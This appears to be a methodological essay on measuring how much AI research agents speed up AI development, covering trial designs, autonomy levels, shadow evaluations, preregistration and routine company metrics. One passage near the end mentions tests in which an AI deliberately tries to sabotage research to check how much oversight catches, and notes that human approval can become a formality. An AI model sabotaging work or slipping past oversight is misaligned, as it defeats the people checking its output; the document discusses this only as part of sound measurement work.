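If agents are a treatment, the progress attributable to AI is the difference in progress between the company with agents and without them. If agents are an input, their contribution is their share of spending multiplied by their growth, and it can be split into a part from running more agents and a part from better agents. Cunningham and colleagues make this split possible by treating the number of effective AI researchers as the quantity of inference compute times a quality adjustment.

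For example, suppose that inference stays at 10% of spending while its quantity grows tenfold, and that models improve by 16 points on the index. Suppose also that each point is equivalent to about 22% more agents, which makes the conversion number 0.2. Running more agents then multiplies research effort by 1.26, and having better ones multiplies it by 1.38, for a combined factor of 1.73. A company that wants to measure the effect of its latest models should report 1.38. If it wants to measure how much agents have helped its research, 1.73 is closer, but it should subtract whatever the extra inference compute would have added if used for experiments.

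Treating agents as an input can also make them seem to add nothing. If OpenAI has divided its chips well, the last chip it gives to agents adds about as much as the last chip it gives to experiments. A study that moved a few chips from one use to the other would then find almost no difference, even though removing every agent would slow OpenAI down a great deal. Measuring what agents contribute in total requires a large change in chips, because small changes only show whether the company has the balance right.

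Kwa estimates that if a company's computing power grew eightfold in two years while its researchers' uplift reached 3.5, its progress would be 5.1 times as fast. Only a factor of 2 would count as AI's contribution, because the rest comes from chips. But better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and note that outside investment currently pays for most of the spending. Some of the extra chips that AI's success pays for count as AI's contribution if investors paid because of what the agents could do, but none do if the company would have raised the same money without agents.

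## Study designs that state treatment, unit and comparison in advance

In this invented example, an AI developer has many similar research teams and gives three-quarters of them the same extra budget for three months. Some must spend it on agents, some on new researchers and some on chips for experiments. The remaining teams get nothing extra. At the end, the developer counts how many of each team's model improvements passed review. Teams that bought agents average 6.

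| Comparison arm | Accepted improvements per team | Gain from agents | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra budget | 4 | 50% | Whether to spend the money on agents at all |
| New researchers | 5 | 20% | Whether to buy agents or hire |
| Experiment compute | 5.5 | 9% | Whether new chips should run agents or experiments |

Reporting only the 50% gain over teams with no extra budget would give agents too much credit, because teams that spent the money on chips got three-quarters of the same gain (1.5 extra improvements out of 2). But the 20% gain over teams that hired researchers understates how useful agents are to a manager with money to spend, because agents produced twice as many additional improvements per dollar as hiring did. If the extra budget was $600,000 per team, each additional improvement cost $300,000 with agents, $400,000 with chips and $600,000 with new researchers.

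The company has to choose these arms before the quarter starts. If it runs only the agent teams and the teams with no extra budget, it can't calculate the 9% later, because no comparable team spent the money on chips. This example varies what a budget buys, but a study of agents can be set up in at least three other ways.

| Design | Unit | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or people | A research question | Average grade if agents ran every question on a list, minus the average if people ran them all at the same cost |
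| Degrees of autonomy | A project | Average grade if agents made a stated set of decisions themselves, minus the average if they referred those decisions to a person |
| Extra budget | A team | Average accepted improvements if every team spent the money on agents, minus the average if every team spent it on the alternative |
| Shadow evaluation | A question that people have answered but not published | Grade that those people give the agents' answer, under a stated budget |

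### Assigning questions to agents or people

Research managers write a list of, say, 60 questions, with a one-page brief for each, before anyone knows who will get which question. A random draw sends half to agent-run teams and half to human-run teams. Both kinds of team have the same cap on total spending, including salaries, tokens and chips. The agent-run teams also have a cap on overseer hours, perhaps ten per project. Without it, a manager who cared about a question could turn an agent-run project into an ordinary one by putting 100 hours of human work into it. Graders from outside the teams then mark all 60 reports without knowing who wrote them. They mark unfinished projects as they stand, because dropping them would make the kind of team that fails more often look better than it is.

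Randomly assigning questions to agents or people stops managers from giving agents the questions that suit them. It also makes the estimand easy to state, provided the study specifies whether people in the human-run arm may use AI. In a company where everyone uses coding agents, a ban would be hard to enforce, so people in the human-run arm will probably direct AI closely. The study then measures the gain from delegating a project to agents rather than using AI as an assistant.

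The weak point is that the list of questions has to leave out projects that people couldn't attempt within the caps, and agents may be most valuable on those projects. Researchers can at least report how many questions the managers removed for this reason. If the managers removed 20 of 80 questions, the result applies only to the other 60.

### Varying how much agents may decide

The main reason people avoided METR's second trial or withheld tasks from it was that they might have to work without AI. A trial can remove this problem by giving every arm AI and randomizing which decisions agents must refer to a person. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an open AI model, includes a five-level scale that would suit such a trial because it specifies what people still decide when AI runs experiments. At level 3, AI designs routine experiments and adapts the plan, but refers major failures, budget changes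 and important interpretations to people. At level 4, AI plans, runs and analyses one experiment after another within an objective and resource limits that people have set. At level 5, it also chooses the research questions.

A trial could randomly assign projects to level 3 or level 4 rules, with the same model, tokens and chips in both arms, and record the overseers' hours as well as the grades. Suppose level 3 projects averaged a grade of 5 with 30 hours of oversight, and level 4 projects averaged 4.5 with 6 hours. The company would learn that level 3 rules raised the average grade by half a point but took 24 more hours of its researchers' time per project, and could decide whether the higher grade justified the extra time.

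A trial in the social sciences has already compared two degrees of AI autonomy. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) examines how well teams check whether published results can be reproduced. According to the working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some had AI assistance, and some only guided an AI that did the checking. Brodeur and colleagues report that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than those that only guided the AI, but that teams without AI found significantly more than either.

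A trial with only the two AI arms would have shown that closer human involvement helped, but not that people did better at this task without AI. The AI in the trial is at least a year and a half old, so its results are a poor guide to current agents. Still, it reproduced 37% of results by itself, which Brodeur and colleagues think could be useful where nobody has the time or money for human checks.

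An experimenter who changes an agent's autonomy often changes something else too. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares two versions of an AI pipeline for social science. In one, a person must approve the work at certain points before it continues, and fixed programs build the data and run the statistics. The other has no approvals, and the AI model writes the code for those steps. The paper reports a substantial gap between the two versions, and its subtitle credits human oversight, but some or all of the gap could come from the fixed programs. Adding two arms, one with fixed programs and no approvals and one with AI-written code and approvals, would separate the two effects.

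*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents that differed in only one component, the method for deciding what to try next. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks. All 324 runs used the same AI model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor, a limit of 100 experiments and a final test that the agents never saw. The simplest method, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, improved results by an average of 0.192 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure. The best of the elaborate methods improved them by 0.193. If each agent had used its own editor, a difference in results could have come from either the method or the editor.

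The shared editor is cruder than the software researchers normally use, because it calls the model only once per edit and gets no feedback from other tools. The ranking may not hold with better software.

Overseers can also erase the difference between two levels of autonomy. If people in the level 3 arm approve every request without reading it, their agents in effect work at level 4. Chan and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match practice, because companies may readily grant exceptions or treat approval as a formality. A study should therefore log what overseers approved and rejected.

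### Varying what an extra budget buys

The example at the start of this section follows this design. Every option costs the same and all teams keep the AI they already have, so the trial matches the choice a manager faces.

The main problem is that teams can shift their existing budgets. Suppose a team already spends $400,000 a quarter on experiment compute and must spend an extra $600,000 on it. The team can obey the rule and move its original $400,000 to agents. Its spending on experiment compute then grows by only $200,000, and the company ends up comparing agents with a mixture that is mostly agents. To prevent this, the company can freeze each team's existing budget or, if that is impractical, report each team's total spending on people, agents and experiments.

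The trial also has to last long enough for new researchers to become productive, and it needs many teams to detect small differences. If teams' results typically vary by two improvements around the average, a standard rule of thumb gives about 16 teams per arm to detect the gap of 2 between agents and no extra budget. Detecting the gap of 0.5 between agents and experiment compute would take about 256 per arm, more than any AI developer is likely to have. The company could pool results from several quarters or accept a rough answer.

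### Shadow evaluations

In the study described in the section on outcomes, Kirgis and colleagues had researchers grade agents' answers to questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it. The answer is not on the web or in the model's training data, and the graders have spent months on the question. The design also closely resembles delegation, since researchers hand over their own question and judge what comes back.

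The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether it is possible to break an AI model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other team, from the University of Toronto and elsewhere, asked for a detector that raises an alarm when an AI model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought sufficient.

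The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents. It had a virtual machine, web access, credits for renting chips and several AI reviewers to consult.

| | Persona question | Detector question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $3,000 model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| When the agent narrowed its search | After 5 hours, having planned 42 | Within 14 hours, after rejecting six approaches |
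| References cited (original paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |
| Originality grade | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall grade | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both graders praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. Later, however, the agents dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data, and they never started again with a new approach when reviewers objected. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to poor judgement about what research is publishable, a lack of creative problem-solving, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. Their co-authors disagree about the causes, and some blame faulty reasoning for failures that others attribute to a lack of creativity.

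People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that was crashing the agent's sessions and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. They also extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, after both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a "Weak Reject". In the persona project, the agent spent part of the extra day on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

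The extension makes the rejections more convincing, because the agents failed even with extra time. If the papers had been accepted, the extension would have been a problem, because the organisers granted it after seeing the drafts. A study that allows extensions should say beforehand who can get one and when.

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that estimate were right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even if agents could answer half of such questions well, both would fail a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative than the grades, because the same mistakes recurred across projects and when the team repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running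 in Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to scale one up.

The set-up may have made agents look worse than they are. It required them to write a paper and gave them no way to report that the question remained open, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. The grading was not blind, and one member of the core team had co-written the original detector paper. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their interpretation.

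A shadow evaluation also has no proper comparison arm. The original papers took far longer than six days and used many more hours of chip time, so they show what people can do with more resources. To estimate uplift, the organisers would need other researchers who had not seen the original paper to attempt the question under the same limits, and graders to mark both answers without knowing which was which. This would take a good deal of expert time for each question.

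A less expensive design compares agents' work with published papers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 152 papers that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had selected for talks in 2026. For each paper, agents separately proposed an idea from the papers it cited and a general direction, designed experiments for the paper's actual idea, and wrote up its actual findings. An AI judge scored the results against the original paper from 0 to 1, using a checklist that people had reviewed. The agents' closest idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average, their experiment plans 0.36 and their write-ups 0.65. An AI judge also found that 78% of the agents' ideas mainly combined elements of the papers they had read. In a sample of 20 that people checked by hand, 17 of the agents' ideas did this and none of the human ones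 did.

These scores measure likeness to human research rather than quality, so an agent with a better idea than the paper's would score badly. As in the shadow evaluation, the agents were better at identifying the broad problem than at working out a specific method. Si and colleagues had to use an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for their main runs because newer ones might have learned about the papers in training. Shadow evaluations use unpublished questions, so they can test the newest models.

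### What a report should state

Rerunning an experiment on agents is much cheaper than rerunning one on people, which makes it easier to keep changing the set-up until the result looks good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers might make after seeing early results, such as switching model versions, giving one condition more tokens, changing the number of agents or excluding runs. If a researcher tries ten independent variations and none has any real effect, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is about 40%. Preregistration, which means filing the plan before collecting data, lets readers see which choices the researcher made before seeing any results.

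Descriptions of the human role are often vague. According to *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), a "team" of people and AI can mean anything from one person taking advice to a classroom or a hospital ward. It recommends starting with who acts, who has authority and who sees the AI's output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without saying what that person checks, what information they have or how often they are right.

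These are the items that a study of agent-run research should state, ideally before it starts.

| Item | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| The decision or question the study serves | Whether readers need the 50%, the 20% or the 9% |
| What the comparison arm gets, including any AI | Whether the gain comes from agents or from extra money, and over which alternative |
| Model version, and what happens if a new one comes out | Whether all the projects tested the same agents |
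| Software, memory, number of agents and how they communicate | Whether a gain comes from the model or from the system around it |
| Separate limits on tokens, experiment compute and calendar time, with the amounts used | Whether agents ran out of ideas, money or time |
| The question's wording, starting code and any hints | How much of the result people supplied in advance |
| Decisions that agents may make without asking | Whether the treatment is assistance, delegation or autonomy |
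| Overseers' number, expertise, hours and projects each | Whether a saving for one person became work for another |
| What overseers saw, and how many planted errors they caught | Whether approval was a real check |
| Every intervention, with its time and reason, and the rule for extensions | Which results the agents reached alone |
| The unit, and what units share | How many independent observations there are |
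| Who judges the results, whether they know the source, and how many attempts each arm had | Whether the best of many tries is competing with a single try |
| How the analysis treats unfinished projects and excluded runs | Whether failures disappeared from the average |

Kirgis and colleagues report most of these, so readers can see that the agents stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. If they had reported only the $3,000 limit, it would have seemed that the agents needed more money.

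### Routine metrics instead of experiments

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that combine experiments with routine measurements. Five come from controlled tests, two from staff surveys, three from records of everyday work, and four from facts about the organisation, such as headcount and how it divides its chips. One of the tests is a randomized comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with rules for how people and AI interact. They include it although they say it takes "significantly more effort" than benchmarks or surveys.

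Routine metrics are a strong choice for noticing change. Companies already record much of the data, and the metrics can cover a whole company, which is too large a unit for a trial. Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't detect this change because the scores don't show how much work a company has automated.

But metrics do not show why they changed. A rising share of research spending on computing power could mean that agents are replacing people, or that the company is running larger training runs or wasting chips. Headcount is also ambiguous, because companies may keep hiring while people remain the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues add that most of their metrics lag behind events. If AI automated everything except the choice of research direction, the metrics might show high automation without faster progress. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while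 barely changing the metrics.

In the opening example, metrics would show that teams with agents produced 6 improvements and spent more on inference, but not that the same teams would have produced 5.5 with more chips.

Routine metrics are still a good place for a company to start, partly because they make experiments easier to run. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would supply overseer hours, and permission lists would show what agents may decide. Tests in which an AI deliberately tries to sabotage research would show how much the company's oversight catches. Another metric records defects in AI-written work along with how thoroughly people reviewed it. Reviewers probably look hardest at the riskiest work, so carefully reviewed work could contain more defects than unchecked work even if review removed many of them. Measuring whether review works therefore requires some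 randomization. If the company randomly chose which outputs got a full review, the metric would become a small experiment.

### Developers that grade their own work

Companies hold the data, choose the metrics and can decide what to publish, and they have incentives both to understate and to overstate automation. Chan and colleagues note that a company could understate automation for fear of government intervention. It might also hide a result in which people working with AI greatly outperformed AI alone, since that would undermine its marketing of agents. Outsiders therefore can't simply adjust a company's figure up or down.

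Companies can also announce a gain without saying how they measured it. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's safety and testing does not mention the claim. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the claim means without knowing what the researchers would otherwise have done or how much they helped Sol.

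Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organisations check companies' results or collect the data themselves under a standard procedure, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. In an experiment, the company could supply the models, chips and staff, while an independent organisation held the list of questions, made the random draw, kept the preregistered plan and chose the graders. The company could still influence the study, for example by assigning its best overseers to the agent arm, but it could not pick the questions or discard a bad result unnoticed.

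Outside researchers have views of their own too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge theirs and suggest working with people who expect a different result. Getting access to the strongest models is a harder problem. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, on their questions because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI research. Outside researchers must either test a weaker system than the one a company uses internally or depend on the company for access.
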